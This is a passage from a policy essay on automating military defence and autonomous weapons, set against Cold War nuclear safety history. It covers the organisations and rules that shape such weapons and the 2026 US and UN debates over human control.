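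Guetlein's plan resembles the conditional control that Arceneaux describes for nuclear forces, because people would give up control during a crisis, which keeps the risk low on ordinary days. But somebody would have to decide when to switch, perhaps while expecting an attack as strongly as the crew of the Vincennes did. Bode and Watts cite a 1987 American law that permits ballistic missile defences to use lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". They say nobody has defined the phrase. It could mean a decision on each shot or a single decision to turn on the automatic mode.

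People might keep a supervisory role. Defense One (2025) quoted Dan Wald, who directs AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, on moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" so that missile defences can act faster. Hawley's experience suggests that people perform this role worst. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon is looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. More accurate classification would help with both sides of the dilemma, since a wrong classification led to the loss of the Tornado, but it would also give supervisors more reason to stop checking.

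The time pressure would be worst for interceptors designed to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. An expert quoted in Scientific American says the system would have only minutes to detect a launch, recognise it as a threat and decide. A wrong decision might destroy another country's scientific rocket, one like the Norwegian rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995. This part of Golden Dome may never be built. Defense One reports that Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that orbiting interceptors would not go into production if they were unaffordable.

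### Automatic defence of computer networks

Cyberattacks can leave even less time. Feaver and Geers compare them with the nuclear attacks for which Eisenhower gave his commanders advance authority to respond. Those commanders would probably have had time to think first, but malicious code can do its damage before anyone has examined the evidence. Feaver and Geers conclude that predelegating authority may not be enough and that some defensive responses will have to be automatic.

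Some writers think automation is easy to justify when it only blocks a cyberattack. Defenders can isolate malicious code without knowing who sent it, and system administrators already have the authority to do so. A mistake may interrupt legitimate traffic, but people can usually restore it.

The case for advance authority weakens as the response moves into other people's networks. Feaver and Geers consider stopping a single process on an attacking computer, shutting the whole computer down and, in extreme cases, physically destroying it. The attacker might have taken over that computer from an innocent owner, or it might also serve a hospital. Significant retaliation requires knowing who the attacker is, which can take a long investigation. A serious counterattack also needs so much human planning that advance authority would save little time.

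Speed is a weaker argument for delegating authority than it first appears, because many cyber operations go through several stages at human pace and defenders can interrupt them. Feaver and Geers also note that cyber attacks do not threaten a country's survival, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of delegation. But they warn that defensive authority tends to expand. Nuclear predelegation was easiest to justify for air defence, but presidents extended it to retaliation. Feaver and Geers think such expansion is even more likely with cyber weapons, because these weapons do less damage.

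### Whether defence is the safe kind of autonomy

Supporters of defensive autonomy can point out that a gun protecting a ship covers a small area for a limited time and fires mostly at incoming munitions. Bode and Watts quote the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate under meaningful human control. Holding fire can also lead to many deaths, as it did on the Stark. Under the decision rule described earlier, that risk justifies firing on weaker evidence.

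But weapons fired in defence can still hit civilians, and air defences have shot down other airliners besides Flight 655. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher had apparently been operating without the command and radar vehicles that normally accompany it. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. By Iran's account, the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to decide. It is unclear whether either system was in automatic mode, so these cases show the danger of hurried air defence more than the danger of autonomy itself.

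Autonomous defences are safest when nothing harmless could be mistaken for the target and a mistake would do little harm. A gun that fires only at mortar shells falling on a base comes close to meeting both conditions, as does a program that blocks malicious traffic on its owner's network. A system that shoots at aircraft near an airport does not, even if its purpose is defensive.

Restricting an automatic mode to one type of target helps, but the restriction has to hold until impact. The Patriot batteries that shot down the F-18 were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. Once the interceptor was in the air, its seeker could still home in on an aircraft.

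## The organisations and rules that press for each side

Hawley warned of the dangers of Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns, and nobody acted. An engineer who finds a danger in a weapon needs the support of someone who can order a fix. During the Cold War, organisations with opposed duties shared the power to order fixes to American nuclear weapons, and their disputes largely determined the balance between always and never.

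### Commands that wanted readiness, laboratories that wanted safety

Strategic Air Command had to be able to attack at any hour, so its generals argued for readiness. By 1960 they kept about a third of their bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and a bad result in a surprise inspection could end a commander's career. They also cared about safety and had checklists for almost everything. But when a safeguard could delay a launch, as the Minuteman locks could, the command tended to put the launch first.

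The Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories designed the warheads and would have shared the blame for an accidental explosion, but they would not have had to fight a war with the weapons. Sandia's engineers were also fairly independent of their military customers. AT&T managed Sandia for the government without profit until 1993, so engineers there could annoy the Air Force without losing their jobs.

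Congress had its own specialists in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a group of nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep them "fully and currently informed", even about secret matters. In late 1960 some members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one base they found a lone American soldier with a rifle guarding allied fighters loaded with nuclear bombs. The committee pressed the incoming Kennedy administration to act. Sandia had a lock it could demonstrate, and Kennedy ordered locks for the NATO weapons in June 1962.

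### Sixteen years to deal with the older bombs

A warning about older bombs took much longer to have an effect. In the early 1970s a Sandia group under Stan Spray burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would behave in accidents. It found that a charred circuit board could carry current along unintended paths, so a fire might send power around a switch meant to block it. Sandia's staff handed round scorched boards at a presentation for officials, which became known as the "Burned Board" briefing.

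In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, warned the Atomic Energy Commission in a letter about most of the aircraft bombs then in service. Engineers had designed them for long storage and occasional transport, but the Air Force was keeping them on loaded bombers beside runways. Fowler wanted the government to refit the bombs with modern safety devices or retire them, the journalist Eric Schlosser writes in *Command and Control* (2013). But Congress had already voted to abolish the commission, which closed two months later. Congress also abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977.

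The armed forces had arguments for delaying the refit of old bombs. No American nuclear weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, safer bombs were on the way, and refitting the old ones would take money from the new. The argument that safer bombs were coming grew weaker each year the old ones stayed in service.

In September 1980 an engine caught fire on a B-52 that was on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, with nuclear weapons on board. A strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons for about three hours, until a fire inspector climbed into the aircraft and shut off the fuel. Eight years later the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told senators in a closed hearing that if the wind had been different, the fire might have set off the explosive in the missiles and scattered plutonium over a wide area.

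Cheney's 1990 ban on loading those missiles on alert bombers came almost 16 years after Fowler's letter. That December, three physicists led by Sidney Drell told Congress that only slightly more than half of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system, which had entered service in 1977. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert, which reduced the danger more than any refit could have. Sandia had been making much the same case since 1974. It prevailed after public testimony, when the Cold War was ending and there was less to lose by reducing readiness.

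### Sagan and the high-reliability reply

Sagan tested two theories about such organisations in *The Limits of Safety*. The first came from high-reliability theorists, many of them at Berkeley, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that organisations could run dangerous technology with almost no accidents if leaders put safety first, provided backups, trained people constantly and learned from mistakes. The second was Perrow's theory of inevitable accidents, described earlier. Strategic Air Command seemed a good case for the first theory because it had money, discipline and a strong safety record.

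Sagan nevertheless found failures in 1962 that the record did not show. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on most of the test missiles at Vandenberg in California. It then launched another missile from the same base in a test scheduled before the crisis, apparently without anyone asking how this might look to Moscow. At Malmstrom in Montana, crews hurried to get the first Minuteman missiles ready before a second launch centre was working, so the safeguard that required two centres to agree could not operate. The improvised arrangement made an unauthorised launch easier.

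He also found that one backup created a new danger. The command kept a nuclear-armed B-52 flying near the warning radar at Thule so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. If the bomber had crashed into the base, it might have cut off the radar and its communications at once, just as a real attack would. A B-52 did crash a few miles from the base in 1968. Sagan argued that such dangers persist because people who expect blame have reason to keep quiet, and secrecy keeps outsiders from asking.

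Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had misread them. He said they had described how some organisations achieve very good records, and had never claimed that the same habits would guarantee safety anywhere. La Porte thought the two theories addressed different questions. His side can also point out that none of the failures Sagan found led to a detonation, as one would expect if several layers of protection each caught some errors.

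La Porte is right that Sagan's cases do not refute a theory about what usually helps. But they undermine a common use of that theory, which is to trust an organisation because its own reports show no problems. Sagan found the failures about 30 years later, using declassified documents and interviews. La Porte's work found that reliable organisations tend to have well-informed outsiders watching them, so the findings on both sides support giving someone outside the command access to information about its mistakes.

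### Who plays these parts for autonomous weapons

| Part | Cold War nuclear weapons | American autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User who wants readiness | Strategic Air Command | The armed services and a planned Autonomous Warfare Command |
| Designer who finds the dangers | Government-owned laboratories | Mostly companies competing for contracts |
| Civilian check | Atomic Energy Commission | Senior review inside the Pentagon |
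| Watcher in Congress | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Armed services and spending committees |

The biggest difference between nuclear and autonomous weapons is in the organisations that design them. A company that sells drones knows their weaknesses better than anyone, but loses money if it reports one that delays a sale. The engineers who worked on nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories had no such financial reason to stay silent.

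Independent testers could make up for some of this. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

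The draft would also write the existing review into law and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record comes closest to what Sagan found missing in 1962, provided that units can report a near miss without ruining someone's career. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not simply taking the never side.

### The senior review

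Under Directive 3000.09, four senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons, in two stages. The Congressional Research Service lists them.

| Official | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Approves | Approves |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approves | Approves |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Approves | |
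| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | | Approves |

On paper this rule is demanding, because a weapon must pass every check. Suppose each official would approve a sound weapon 95 per cent of the time and a dangerous one half the time. With six independent approvals, about 74 per cent of sound weapons and 1.6 per cent of dangerous ones would pass. If the two officials who sign twice always repeat their first answer, there are only four real checks, and about 81 per cent of sound weapons and 6 per cent of dangerous ones would pass. Even more dangerous weapons would pass if all four officials relied on the same weak test report.

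The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. It also requires new tests when the way a system operates changes, for instance through machine learning. These rules guard against the danger that a software update can make a safe weapon unsafe. But an update may also correct a fault or counter a new jammer, and a unit waiting for approval would have to keep using the old version or stop using the weapon.

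The review's record is mostly secret. In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no programme had met the conditions or officials had waived the review for any that did. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and it had disclosed little more by June 2026.

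Tan takes the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive fully autonomous weapons. Tan knows of no reports to the contrary, but also of no Pentagon statement confirming it. Since the directive lets officials approve such weapons, this interpretation depends heavily on the lack of reports that they have done so.

Some weapons may need only a change of policy to become fully autonomous. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. If that rule is all that keeps the drones semi-autonomous, a commander under pressure could abandon the rule far faster than engineers could add a new capability.

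Insiders can check whether the review was done by looking for the signatures. Outsiders have one check on the waiver for urgent military need, which is the review's main loophole. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has passed a law requiring the defence secretary to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver will last. The committees can then object, but the weapon may already have been used by the time they receive the notice.

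### The June 2026 order and a command for drones

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 mostly presses for speed. The White House told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. It also asked for reliable, controllable systems and standard ways to test them. The test methods were due by 3 October, a month after the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. On that timetable, officials would have revised the rules before they had standard methods for showing whether a weapon met them.

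CSIS points out that the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A yearly review could help either side, because officials could use it to tighten a rule after an accident or to loosen one whenever it was inconvenient for a programme.

The memorandum also replaced a 2024 predecessor and its guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI in ways that would remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum does not include this prohibition, but it announces no change in nuclear policy, and other rules may still contain the same restriction.

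DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Gallego asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops autonomous weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The answer would help show whether anyone inside has the job of pressing for the never side. Gallego asked for a reply by 26 June, but none appears to be public.

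On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a larger organisation, Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that a four-star officer would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, and each armed service would set up its own component. The planning team aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, according to a one-page memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

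The mission statement in that memo is about building unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States. The passages Vincent quotes do not mention wrongful attacks or testing. A mission statement is a poor guide to how an organisation will behave, and Strategic Air Command's would have looked similar, but its warheads came from laboratories that reported to someone else. The new command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", including some power over acquisition, so the same general might both demand a weapon quickly and help decide whether it was ready.

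Congress could separate those roles, since a new combatant command needs its approval. The Senate draft includes both a robotics command and the rules on human judgement, so legislators could make one a condition of the other. Their leverage is limited because, according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, a private company, briefly played a role similar to Sandia's. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, rejected contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label associated with firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Arms Control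 Association calls the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic unprecedented.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said they needed safeguards that did not yet exist. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could lawfully do. Elected leaders and the officers under them, not companies, answer for the use of force. The military also did not want to ask a contractor's permission in the middle of an operation.

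The Pentagon has a strong argument about who should decide. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander might discover during an attack that one component of a weapon was off limits. The same "always" problem arises when someone outside the chain of command holds a weapon's code. But the military knows about a contractual prohibition beforehand and can plan around it or buy elsewhere. A supplier that can switch off a system already in use threatens readiness much more. The June memorandum's rule against companies blocking military AI, described earlier, covers both contractual prohibitions and shutoffs.

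Anthropic had the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether its models were ready, because it knew most about how they fail. Tests on realistic targets, unlike a contract dispute, could settle that question. The company was also a weaker check than Sandia had been, because it answered to its owners and the Pentagon could turn to a competitor with fewer objections. The memorandum now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to voice their doubts.

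### Promises about nuclear decisions

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement the two countries had made together. They stated only a principle, without defining human control or providing for information exchange or inspections. The principle would rule out a fully automatic Perimeter, but a president could satisfy it while relying entirely on a computer's assessment that an attack was under way.

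The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, which covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and intelligence, where AI is more likely to appear first. No outsider can verify this promise either.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 110 states in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it. The non-binding resolution calls on nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that their command systems will remain under human control and will not begin a nuclear attack by themselves. Anyone can check whether a government has published such a policy, but it is harder to check whether its software complies.

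The Senate committee's draft would go further than a promise, though for only one country, by prohibiting in law the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Inspectors with access to the system could check for any way that software could launch a weapon without a person's approval. The draft would not cover AI that chooses nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on that in a separate bill, but the committee left it out of its draft.

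In his 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. Kimball warns that faster processing may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. A president who picks from a list of options is in control only to the extent that people understood how the list was produced.

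### What the Geneva conference decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for binding rules by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference from 16 to 20 November was the last good opportunity to meet that deadline.

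Before the conference opened, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the United States was expected to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a treaty and about a dozen against, including Israel and Russia. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference ran into Saturday morning and the central sentence of its text grew steadily weaker.

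| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

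Løvold writes from the pro-treaty side, and some of this account of closed meetings rests on what delegates reportedly said. The outcome is undisputed, though, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but granted that the glass might be half empty.

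The decision sets a date for a text but no requirements for weapons. Even a binding treaty would need careful wording for anyone to check compliance. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Inspectors could investigate whether a particular attack was aimed at people, but they would have trouble deciding what counts as "adequately". Limits on flight time, area or types of target would be easier to test, though a state could pass an inspection with one version of the software and load another the next day.

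Supporters of a treaty can leave the consensus forum, as Løvold recommends. Governments did so to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties set deadlines for destroying stockpiles, and others can verify the destruction. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could set strict requirements, but it probably wouldn't bind the countries that build the most advanced of these weapons.

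### Fail-safe reviews

Governments could also examine their own nuclear systems without waiting for a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

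The article argues that AI makes earlier reviews a poor guide. Reviewers could then assume that a system behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. Those assumptions may not hold for software that changes often and connects many parts of the force. The people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. If both groups took part in a review, they might discover that two supposedly independent sources of warning used the same program, which neither group would be likely to notice alone.

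A call for reviews remains a principle until somebody sets a date and terms of reference. A legislature can then check whether the review took place, whether the reviewers saw everything they requested and how many recommendations the armed forces carried out. Other countries would learn much less, since a government will not publish the weaknesses of its nuclear command. Governments might still exchange methods, or announce that a review had finished. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states have to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards of this kind.

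Reviewers would also need enough independence to report bad news, and someone would have to follow it up. Fowler's warning about the older bombs was correct and reached the right agency, but the bombs stayed on alert for years.
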